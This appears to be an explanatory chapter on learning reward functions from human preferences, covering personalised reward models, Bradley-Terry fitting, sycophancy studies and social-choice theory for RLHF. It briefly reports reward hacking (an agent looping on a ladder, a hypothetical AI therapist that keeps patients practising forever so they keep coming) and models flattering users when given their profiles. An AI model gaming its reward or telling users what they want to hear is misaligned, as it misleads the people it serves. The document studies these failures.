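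A common way of learning rewards from people's choices produces this confusion. People choose between pairs of short sequences of events, and each choice is treated as a comparison of only the rewards within the two sequences. But people also think about what will happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape counts against the driver within the clips, but most people would presumably prefer the escape.

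Marklund and colleagues prove that if people take future rewards into account in this way, a machine that compares enough single steps learns their value function and treats it as their reward function. For Ana, it would give an ordinary week 0, a week of extra shifts about 97 and the trip about 99. The shifts score almost as high as the trip because, once she is working them, the trip is only a week away.

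Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a learned reward function that gave points for climbing, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist learns that resisting a compulsion for a minute is good for patients, and keeps them practising that forever because a cured patient would stop coming.

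Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for most real cases. The danger arises when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but the means are easy to repeat. If Ana's friend lived next door, the same error might do little harm.

One remedy is a better model of what people compare. Knox and colleagues assume that people compare clips by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. This assumption predicted real people's choices better than assuming they add up the rewards within each clip, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that better matched human preferences. But it requires people to recognise good behaviour, which is harder in tasks they know little about.

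Another remedy is to change the circumstances. If somebody gave Ana a free ticket to visit her friend, she would stop taking extra shifts, and an assistant could infer that she had never wanted the shifts for their own sake. It could also ask her what the money was for.

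## Learning a separate reward function for each person

An assistant can ask Ana what her extra shifts were for, but a company with millions of users cannot interview them all. Developers of language models usually collect comparisons instead, showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model that predicts which outputs people prefer, then use its scores as rewards for training the language model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally produces one reward model for everybody, even though people want different things.

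### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to question x, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

This is the noisily rational model for two options, with a noise level of 1. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

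Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each choice, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person made a choice that the model gave 88%, the penalty is 0.13. If they made the one it gave 12%, the penalty is 2.13, and training changes the rewards more.

The formula has no term for who is choosing, so pooling everyone's choices treats the average opinion as that of a single imaginary user, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). Suppose half of the raters choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The pooled figure is 50%, so the reward model scores the answers equally, just as it would if nobody cared about length. The average also represents the eventual users only if the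 raters resemble them.

Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time. A system that varies its answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everybody about half the time. A system that knew who was asking could give each person the answer they prefer.

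### Choosing after the person is known

The same argument works when people's preferences are less definite. Suppose Ana prefers a brief answer to a detailed one 90% of the time, Ben prefers it 30% of the time, and each is equally likely to ask. A system that doesn't know who is asking should always give the brief answer, which is the preferred one 60% of the time. If it knows who is asking, it can give Ana the brief answer and Ben the detailed one. Ana then gets the answer she prefers 90% of the time and Ben 70% of the time, for an average of 80%.

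Choosing an answer for each person can never do worse on average than giving everyone the same answer. Each person gets whichever answer is better for them, which is at least as good as the fixed answer, so the average is at least as good too. The two approaches do equally well if everyone leans the same way. For example, if Ben preferred the brief answer 60% of the time, both systems would always give the brief answer and would succeed 75% of the time.

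The proof assumes that the system knows what each person prefers. In practice, the system has to estimate those preferences from a few choices, and a bad estimate can do more harm than ignoring the differences between people.

### Shared features and personal weights

Training a whole reward model for Ben would take far more comparisons than he would ever make. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people care about the same features of an answer but weight them differently. Their reward-feature model has the same linear form as Ana's and Ben's reward functions for food, warmth and company:

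r(x, y) for person h = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here each φ is a feature of the answer and each w is the weight that person h gives it. Nobody has to list the features beforehand. The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many raters, labelling each one with an anonymous number for the rater who made it.
2. Train a neural network that computes the features, together with one list of weights per rater, to predict these choices.
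3. Freeze the network, so that the features no longer change.
4. Ask a new person to make some comparisons, and find the weights that make those choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.

The last step is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It fits only a few numbers, and the search for them cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

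Suppose the network has learned two features, which happen to correspond to detail and humour. One answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for humour, and another scores 1 for each.

| | Weights (detail, humour) | Reward for the detailed answer | Reward for the funnier answer | Chance of preferring the funnier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Ben | (1, 3) | 2 | 4 | 88% |

If half of the raters are like Ana and half are like Ben, a pooled model learns that the funnier answer wins 57.5% of the time, so it gives Ana the funnier answer too.

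Ben does not need to explain why he likes an answer, since the method uses only his choices. But the learned features have no names, so someone would have to work out what each one measures before telling Ben what the system has inferred about him. Barreto and colleagues expect the linear form to make this easier, and suggest that developers could add their own features, such as factual accuracy or safety.

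### More answers or more people

A model could predict its raters very well and still fail for everyone else. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on this risk. They measure the model's errors with the logarithmic penalty, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If m raters each make n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average error on these comparisons differs from its average error in the whole population by at most

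(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

A measures how much the error varies from one comparison to another for the same person. B measures how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons per rater shrink A/n but leave B untouched. With A at 0.1, B at 0.02 and δ at 5%, the limits are:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
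| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.054 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.016 |

With 100 raters, the limit never falls below 0.053, however many questions they answer. More comparisons from Ana and Ben would reveal nothing about people who are unlike both of them, so only more raters can remove this part of the error.

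For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Barreto and colleagues offer this result as a guide to allocating a budget, but it is poor advice if taken literally, because someone who makes a single comparison reveals almost nothing about their own weights, and the network needs to learn from differences between raters. They also show that when people agree, a personal model may need more data than a pooled model to reach the same accuracy, because it has more to learn.

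### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They defined 13 measurable features of an answer, including its length, its proportion of adverbs, its alliteration and its use of synonyms for words in the question. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different users. A user always chose the answer with the higher total score across the features. In the main comparison, 60 of these users served as raters for about 61,000 pairs of answers. The model had to learn 32 features of its own from the raters' choices, without being given the original 13.

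They then tested it on 500 new users. A pooled reward model predicted these users' choices 62.6% of the time. The personal model's accuracy depended on how many comparisons it had from each user:

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Thirty comparisons gave most of the benefit. But with five or fewer, the personal model did worse than the pooled one, so a sensible system would start from the average weights and move towards personal ones as it gathered evidence.

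Personal weights improved accuracy only when the features came from training that distinguished between raters. When the researchers fitted personal weights to the pooled model's features, accuracy with ten comparisons was 62.9%, about the same as without personal weights. The pooled model averaged across raters and had apparently lost the distinctions on which they disagreed.

Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when their prompts included ten of a user's choices. This is weak evidence about current models, and the test was unusual because it asked the models to detect a taste for adverbs. In a follow-up test with a user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten, so it seems to have applied its own standard of a good answer and ignored the examples.

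Barreto and colleagues came closer to real preferences by using existing reward models as simulated users. Developers had trained these models on human choices, so each one represented a group of people. They trained on all but one of the simulated users and adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. In most cases the personal model matched or clearly beat the pooled one. The researchers expect a larger advantage with individuals, because each reward model had already averaged away the disagreements within its group. But individuals are also less consistent than reward models, which always give the same answer to the same question.

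### Tests with real people

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes the same architecture, developed independently, and a test on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned that person's weights from the first 15 pairs and used the weights to tailor one answer in each of the other 15. Volunteers preferred the tailored answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (plausible range 57% to 77%). The result is encouraging because 15 comparisons take only a few minutes, but the sample is small and the test did not measure whether the preference would last a month.

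Larger studies use recorded choices. The PRISM dataset contains conversations between language models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a pooled Bradley-Terry model predicted these people's preferences about 63% of the time, whether it was built on a language model with 8 billion parameters or one with 70 billion. On choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers, the larger model raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. Disagreement between people could explain why size did not help on PRISM, since no pooled model can correctly predict the choices of people who want opposite things. Inconsistent answers from the same person would also limit accuracy.

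Researchers who use real data also have to choose between many people and many answers per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users, uses data from 1,287 PRISM participants with an average of six conversations each. Another of its datasets has about 3,750 comparisons per person, but from only 40 people. Many researchers still avoid the problem by constructing artificial users, as *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does in all three of its benchmarks.

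In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied systems that, like many assistants, record facts about a user and consult them later instead of fitting weights. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts from real conversations and had them write personalised answers. Human judges rated 54.6% of these as no better than a generic answer, even though the models had received only facts that most of the judges had already marked as relevant.

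An assistant in everyday use would also have to find the relevant facts itself, and Zhang and colleagues found errors at that stage too. One model inferred from a single translation request that the user was learning French, and from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. The five models marked 40–60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a new question, while human judges marked about 20%. In both tasks the judges were deciding on behalf of other people, so they may have missed what the users would have liked. Reward models trained on the judges' ratings predicted those ratings with a correlation of only about 0.3, but the judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with one another, so there was little common standard for a reward model to learn.

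### Learning from examples and response times

An alternative to fitting weights for a new person is to put some of their choices into a model's input and let it infer the pattern without further training. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini and GPT-4o. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models specifically to do this and found that choices alone can mislead them.

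Choices show which answer a person prefers much better than how strongly they prefer it. Suppose one answer has an extra unit of humour, and each choice scores 1 if the person picks the funnier answer and −1 if not. Someone with a weight of 4 on humour picks it 98% of the time, for an average score of 0.96. Doubling the weight to 8 raises the average only to 0.999. Sun and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) that estimates weights by multiplying such averages by fixed numbers. No fixed number can be right for everyone, so some error remains even with unlimited examples.

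They correct this with response times. In a common model of decision-making, a person accumulates evidence for the two options until one is far enough ahead, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. The model implies that

difference in reward = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

The table compares this estimate with one made by multiplying the average choice by 2.16, which is correct when the weight is 1. Times are in the model's units.

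| True weight on humour | Average choice | Average response time | Estimate from choices alone | Estimate using response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.121 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.062 | 2.2 | 8 |

Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the simplified transformer, so it does not establish their conclusion that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for more powerful transformers. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, logistic regression can recover the weights from enough varied choices. Response times may still help when there are few choices to learn from.

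They tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, with an even chance of getting either food in the pair they chose. The data included how long people took to decide. Given 16 examples from people it had not seen in training, a model correctly predicted 63% of choices without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, accuracy rose only from 58% to 60.5%. The model's inputs included each person's earlier ratings of the foods, so it did not have to learn their preferences from the examples alone. The researchers also treated several people as one new "type", so the test did not quite measure adaptation to an individual.

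Response times would be harder to interpret outside a laboratory. Ben may take a minute to choose between two answers because he finds them equally good, or because he stepped away from the screen. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect.

### Different tastes or different consistency

Two people with the same tastes can also give different answers if one of them is more careful. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model this difference while keeping one reward function for everybody. They multiply the difference in reward by a number k, which depends on the rater's characteristics:

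P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

If y is 1 point better, a rater with a k of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with a k of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with a k of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative k tends to choose the worse answer. Training alternates between improving the rewards and improving the estimates of k, so raters whose answers look unreliable affect the rewards less.

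Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Each characteristic raises or lowers k relative to a baseline group. Being aged 55 to 64 raised it by 0.28, and being somewhat familiar with language models raised it by 0.20. Fluency in English raised it by only 0.009. People who were unsure whether they had ever used a language model directly had a k 0.08 lower.

Liu and colleagues interpret these numbers as differences in rationality, but the numbers could also reflect differences in taste. Older raters might be more careful than younger ones, or their tastes might be closer to the shared reward function. This is a small version of the problem of the unknown planner. Suppose most raters want detail and Ben reliably picks the funnier answer. A model with one shared reward function can't represent his taste, so it can only fit his choices by giving people like him a low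 or negative k, and it would then discount their answers as mistakes.

Giving each person their own weights as well as their own k would not solve the problem, because doubling all of Ben's weights changes his choices in exactly the same way as doubling his k. Asking him the same question twice would help distinguish a minority taste from carelessness. If he picks the funnier answer both times, he probably prefers it.

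### Gârbacea's case for personal reward functions

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooling people's preferences optimises for an average user who may not exist. A software engineer fixing a fault and a student learning to program want different explanations of the same code, and neither is wrong. If 60% of raters prefer directness and 40% prefer careful qualification, pooled training favours directness for everyone. Fewer people share the majority preference on every feature as the number of features grows. If preferences on three features are independent and the majority is 60% on each, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

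Gârbacea also argues that pooling is unfair, because raters are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated. Personal models would serve people with minority tastes better without serving anyone else worse. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP as evidence that personalisation works. LaMP is a set of tests based on people's reviews, emails and articles. But imitating someone's emails is a different task from giving them good answers, and the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study often saw no improvement.

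Gârbacea argues that a system should adapt its style, tone, length and level of expertise freely to the user. Personalization on sensitive topics and questions of value needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned. Factual accuracy, safety and protection from harm should be the same for everyone.

### Flattery

The best-supported objection is that a system that knows its user will tell them what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this with 3,298 messages from simulated users. Most of the messages invited the model to endorse something doubtful. The study counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement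 by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models tested, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

Demographic facts alone may be enough to make a model more open to a user's opinion. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), profiles containing only such facts had this effect in 74–84% of comparisons, against about half for neutral text. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but it found no such increase in one of its models and notes that models can personalise in many ways without flattering the user.

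These experiments changed what the model read about the user, and did not train a personal reward function. Training one could lead to less flattery or more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people in three large datasets preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and often when agreement was appropriate. Most people's reward functions might therefore give little reward to flattery. But someone who regularly picks the flattering answer would get a reward function that favours it, whereas pooling everyone's choices would have diluted that person's influence.

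Barreto and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard in which the language model writes several answers and the personal reward function only chooses among them. If all the answers are accurate, Ben's weights can affect the humour but not the facts. The safeguard can fail if one of the answers is flattering but false, since his weights may select it.

### Entrenched tastes, privacy and harm to others

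Personal weights describe what someone chose in the past. If an assistant learns that Ana weights food three times as heavily as company, it may keep suggesting good meals at home. She then spends fewer evenings with Ben's friends, whom she might have grown fond of, and her later choices seem to confirm the weights. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that personalised language models increase selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information one already agrees with.

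Gârbacea acknowledges this danger and proposes that systems maximise satisfaction only within limits that guarantee some variety. People may want such limits, since many would rather not live in a bubble. Gârbacea adds that ordinary models have the opposite fault, uniformity, and cites a study in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The study is a reason to worry about uniformity, but it does not show that pooled rewards caused it or that personal rewards would reduce it.

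Privacy is harder to protect because a system might infer sensitive facts, such as someone's politics or health, from seemingly harmless preferences about answers. The reward-feature model helps here because a person's weights are a short list of numbers that could be learned and kept on their own device. The list would still be useful to anyone who wanted to influence that person. A company that knew which arguments Ben finds persuasive could use those arguments to sell him things. Gârbacea replies that pooled systems also manipulate people, by imposing the majority's norms on them. The comparison is weak because a pooled system does not model Ben's particular weaknesses.

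A personal reward function also represents only its owner's preferences. If Ben enjoys humiliating a colleague, a system that serves only his weights will help him do it. Gârbacea's rule is that behaviour that affects other people must follow universal standards, whatever the user prefers. The rule is clear enough for threats and false medical advice, but less clear when Ben wants help to win an argument with his landlord, or when his assistant and Ana's both try to book the last table in a restaurant. Personal weights cannot settle such cases, because the people involved want incompatible things and the same standard has to apply to all of them.

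## Combining the objectives of many people

Suppose five housemates have money for only one thing this month: better heating, a big meal or a gathering with friends. Three feel the cold and rank the options heating, meal, gathering. The other two are always warm and rank them meal, gathering, heating.

If the housemates vote on each pair of options, heating wins, beating both the meal and the gathering by 3 votes to 2. They could instead use the Borda count, in which each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. The meal then wins with 7 points, ahead of heating with 6 and the gathering with 2, because nobody ranks the meal last, while two people rank heating last.

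### Pooled training as a Borda count

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons to train one reward model are in effect using a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the model ranks options by their Borda count.

Suppose a developer repeatedly asks the housemates to choose between random pairs of options and fits one set of rewards to all their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The best fit gives the meal a reward of 0.31, heating 0 and the gathering −1.24.

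| Contest | Actual share of choices | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Heating over meal | 60% | 42% |
| Heating over gathering | 60% | 78% |
| Meal over gathering | 100% | 82% |

Although every individual prediction is wrong, each option's average win rate is the same in the model as in the data, at 60% for heating, 70% for the meal and 20% for the gathering. This is true in general, because training adjusts each option's reward until its predicted average win rate matches the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards end up in the same order as the average win rates, which are the Borda points divided by ten.

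The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any reward. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a version for pairs drawn in other ways, where an option's score is its win rate against the options it tends to be paired with. They also note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. The model then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). Heating wins two contests and the meal one, so this step would switch the housemates' decision from the meal to heating. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, stress that training implements some voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

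Under the Borda count, options that nobody would choose can affect the result. Everyone prefers the meal to the gathering, yet if the gathering were not on the list, heating would beat the meal 3 to 2. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the result. Suppose the list contained four almost identical versions of the meal, and the housemates chose between those versions at random. Each version would win 58% of its contests on average and heating would still win 60%, so heating would come first. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

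People can also gain by lying. If two of the cold housemates claimed to prefer the gathering to the meal, the meal would fall to 5 points and heating would win with 6.

### What the average conceals

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grant gains 9.2 points per user on average, but 80% of users choose the answer without it, so a chatbot trained on users' choices leaves it out.

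The Borda count underrates the grant because it replaces each person's reward for an option with its percentile among that person's rewards for all the options. A student can only rank the information first, however desperately they need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. Pooled training does recover it in one special case, when people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every option.

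Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns the probability of each of several possible scores. Heating would get a wide range because the housemates disagree about it so much. A wide range gives the developer a reason to look for something missing from the data.

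The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answers were more helpful and others which were more harmless. They trained models without data on which standard each rater had used. The mean-and-variance version detected the conflict between the standards, since the answers themselves explained a 0.89 share of the variation for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

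They then tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. When the researchers scored answers by the bottom 1% of their range of scores, the rate fell to 13.4% in the better of the two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But scoring answers this way also combines people's views, since it gives extra influence to whoever likes an answer least. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this research, presents detecting hidden context as the method's main use. That seems right, because a range of scores shows that people disagree but not whose view should prevail.

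### Adding up rewards

To take account of how much people care, the housemates could score the options and add up the scores.

| | Heating | Meal | Gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three cold housemates | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the two warm housemates | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 46 | 23 | 18 |
| Total with the warm housemates' scores times ten | 190 | 203 | 180 |

Heating wins easily at first. Multiplying the warm housemates' scores by ten makes the meal win, even though it changes none of their choices. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) identifies this sensitivity to scale as a major shortcoming of AI systems that add people's reward functions together.

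With heating instead of the meal, the three cold housemates gain 9 points each, or 27 in all, and the two warm ones lose 2 points each, or 4 in all. The meal is therefore better overall only if one point for a warm housemate counts for more than 6.75 points for a cold one. People's choices can't determine this ratio, because they reveal each person's rewards only up to rescaling. Setting it requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from something than another does.

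### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum from assumptions that do not mention adding. In a common version of the theorem, there are three:

- Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each person i has a utility function uᵢ.
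- The preferences of the group, or of a machine acting for it, meet the same conditions.
- If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the group, and if everyone is indifferent, the group is too.

The group's utility function must then be

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + b

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights given to each person and b is a constant. To see why, note that the third assumption makes the group's utility depend only on the individual utilities. Now suppose the housemates toss a coin between heating and the meal. Each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and the group's has to be halfway between its own two utilities. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, guarantees this for every gamble. Multiplying utilities does not. If one option gives two people 4 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 4, a coin toss gives each of them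 2 on average. The product of those averages is 4, although both outcomes have a product of 0.

The theorem holds approximately if its assumptions nearly hold. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a decision-maker who departs only slightly from unanimous preferences must still use something close to a weighted sum.

However, the theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying a warm housemate's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the group's utility function unchanged. If everyone's weight is positive, the theorem rules out the gathering, since everyone prefers the meal, but it allows either heating or the meal. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that equal weights require also assuming symmetry between people. Equal weights are not obviously fair unless the utilities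 are already in comparable units. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis given enough information about people, and that they otherwise depend on value judgements.

The theorem also requires people to agree on probabilities, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. Suppose the housemates consider buying heating if the local football team wins and the meal if it loses. The cold housemates expect a win and the warm ones a loss, so everyone prefers this plan to deciding by coin toss. A machine that gives the team an even chance of winning would rate the plan and the coin toss equally. It must then either go against a unanimous preference or use a probability other than its own.

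The second assumption, that the group maximises expected utility, is also open to doubt. *Measure of Morality* (2025) treats it as a premise of the theorem, and some people would reject it on grounds of fairness. If two people have equal claims to a single ticket, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. But a group that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the toss to both possible outcomes.

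### Proposals for a common scale

The simplest proposal is to give each person's favourite option a 1 and their least favourite a 0. The cold housemates then score heating, the meal and the gathering at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the warm ones score them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Heating wins by 3 to 2.3. This method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, although one person may be choosing between two pleasant evenings while another is ill with cold. Each person's scale also depends on which options are listed. If someone suggests painting the living room black, the cold housemates score it at −90 on their original scale, and the warm ones score it at 8 on theirs, the same as heating. After rescaling, the cold housemates' score for the meal rises from 0.1 to 0.91, so the meal wins by 4.73 to 3, although nobody wants a black living room.

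Another proposal is to measure happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. Ng defends this unit, which the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If heating the house would raise a cold housemate's happiness by twenty units, and eating would raise a warm housemate's by three, heating would help the cold housemate more than eating would help the warm one. The unit has a clear meaning, but people who notice finer differences would count for more, even if their lives mattered no more to them. It also leaves out anything people value beyond how they feel, such as having real friends instead of simulated ones.

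Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a third approach, which starts from how people decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. They imagine being in each friend's position, with that friend's character. Harsanyi represents this with an extended utility function V(A, R), where A is a person's situation and R lists the psychological characteristics that distinguish that person from others. V is the same for everyone, so its values should be comparable between people.

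Harsanyi accepts that people can only estimate V and will often be wrong, especially about those from other cultures. For example, an outsider may be unable to tell whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Rescaling the homeostatic model's formula for one person would not change that person's behaviour. So although the model looks like part of V, using the same formula for everyone does not establish a common unit for comparing people.

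Harsanyi thinks philosophers exaggerate these difficulties for ordinary pleasures and hardships. His view is persuasive for the housemates. If one of them cannot sleep because of the cold and another would merely enjoy a good dinner, we can tell that the first has more at stake without a theory of V.

Even utilities inferred from choices between gambles may measure the wrong thing. If a cold housemate scores heating 10, the meal 1 and the gathering 0, they would accept the meal in place of a gamble with a 10% chance of heating and a 90% chance of the gathering. Someone who hated risk might accept the meal even if the gamble offered a much higher chance of heating, without caring any less about heating. The economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that these utilities merely reflect attitudes to gambling and that such attitudes have no moral significance, but Harsanyi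 disagreed.

### Arrow's theorem and reward models

Arrow did not think people's utilities could be added at all, and asked what a group could do with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a method for combining rankings might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties.
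- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs, for example, does not always produce a ranking. It does for the housemates as they are, but if one of the cold ones came to rank the gathering first, heating second and the meal third, heating would beat the meal by 3 to 2, the meal would beat the gathering by 4 to 1, and the gathering would beat heating by 3 to 2. The group's preferences would then form a cycle, even though each person has a clear ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the last condition, as it did when the gathering helped the meal to win.

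A reward model gives every answer a number, so it always produces a ranking. If it learns only from people's rankings, must handle any rankings they might have, and does not let one person always decide the result, it must therefore sometimes ignore a unanimous preference or let other answers affect how it ranks two answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) adds that a similar result holds for methods that only choose a winner, so asking a model for only its best answer does not avoid the problem.

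The theorem is less of an obstacle when preferences follow a pattern. Suppose five housemates' ideal temperatures are 17, 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. 19 degrees would then win a vote against any other temperature, because at least three of the five would prefer it. The theorem also doesn't apply if people can report how strongly they feel in a way that can be compared between them. It concerns a single ranking shared by the group, so an assistant can still give different housemates different answers.

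### Cycles and richer models

When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of rewards can fit the votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, June 2026) gives an example in which voters prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that wins by two to one must have a reward 0.69 points higher. The first two results would therefore put the first answer 1.39 points above the third, but the last result would put it 0.69 points below.

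A reward model's features can hide such a cycle. The model first turns each answer into a list of features, and it must give the same reward to answers with the same features. Dong and colleagues show that a model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of a perfect forecaster of people's choices, is the sum of two parts: the error from treating different answers as the same, and the error from putting the remaining disagreements on a single scale. More detailed features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more cycles. In experiments on simulated data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

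Detailed features are not harmful in themselves. A model with detailed features and a flexible enough scoring step could match a cruder model by giving equal rewards to the answers that the cruder model doesn't distinguish. In the three-answer example, both kinds of model do best by giving all the answers the same reward. If a model with more detail has a worse total, the cause must therefore be limits on the scoring step or on training. The result does show that a better description of the answers can't remove a cycle.

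A group can deal with a cycle by choosing at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set each option's probability so that no other option or lottery would, on average, beat the option drawn in a majority vote. For the housemates' cycle, the lottery gives heating a 60% chance and the meal and the gathering 20% each. With the original rankings, it gives heating 100%, because heating beats both other options.

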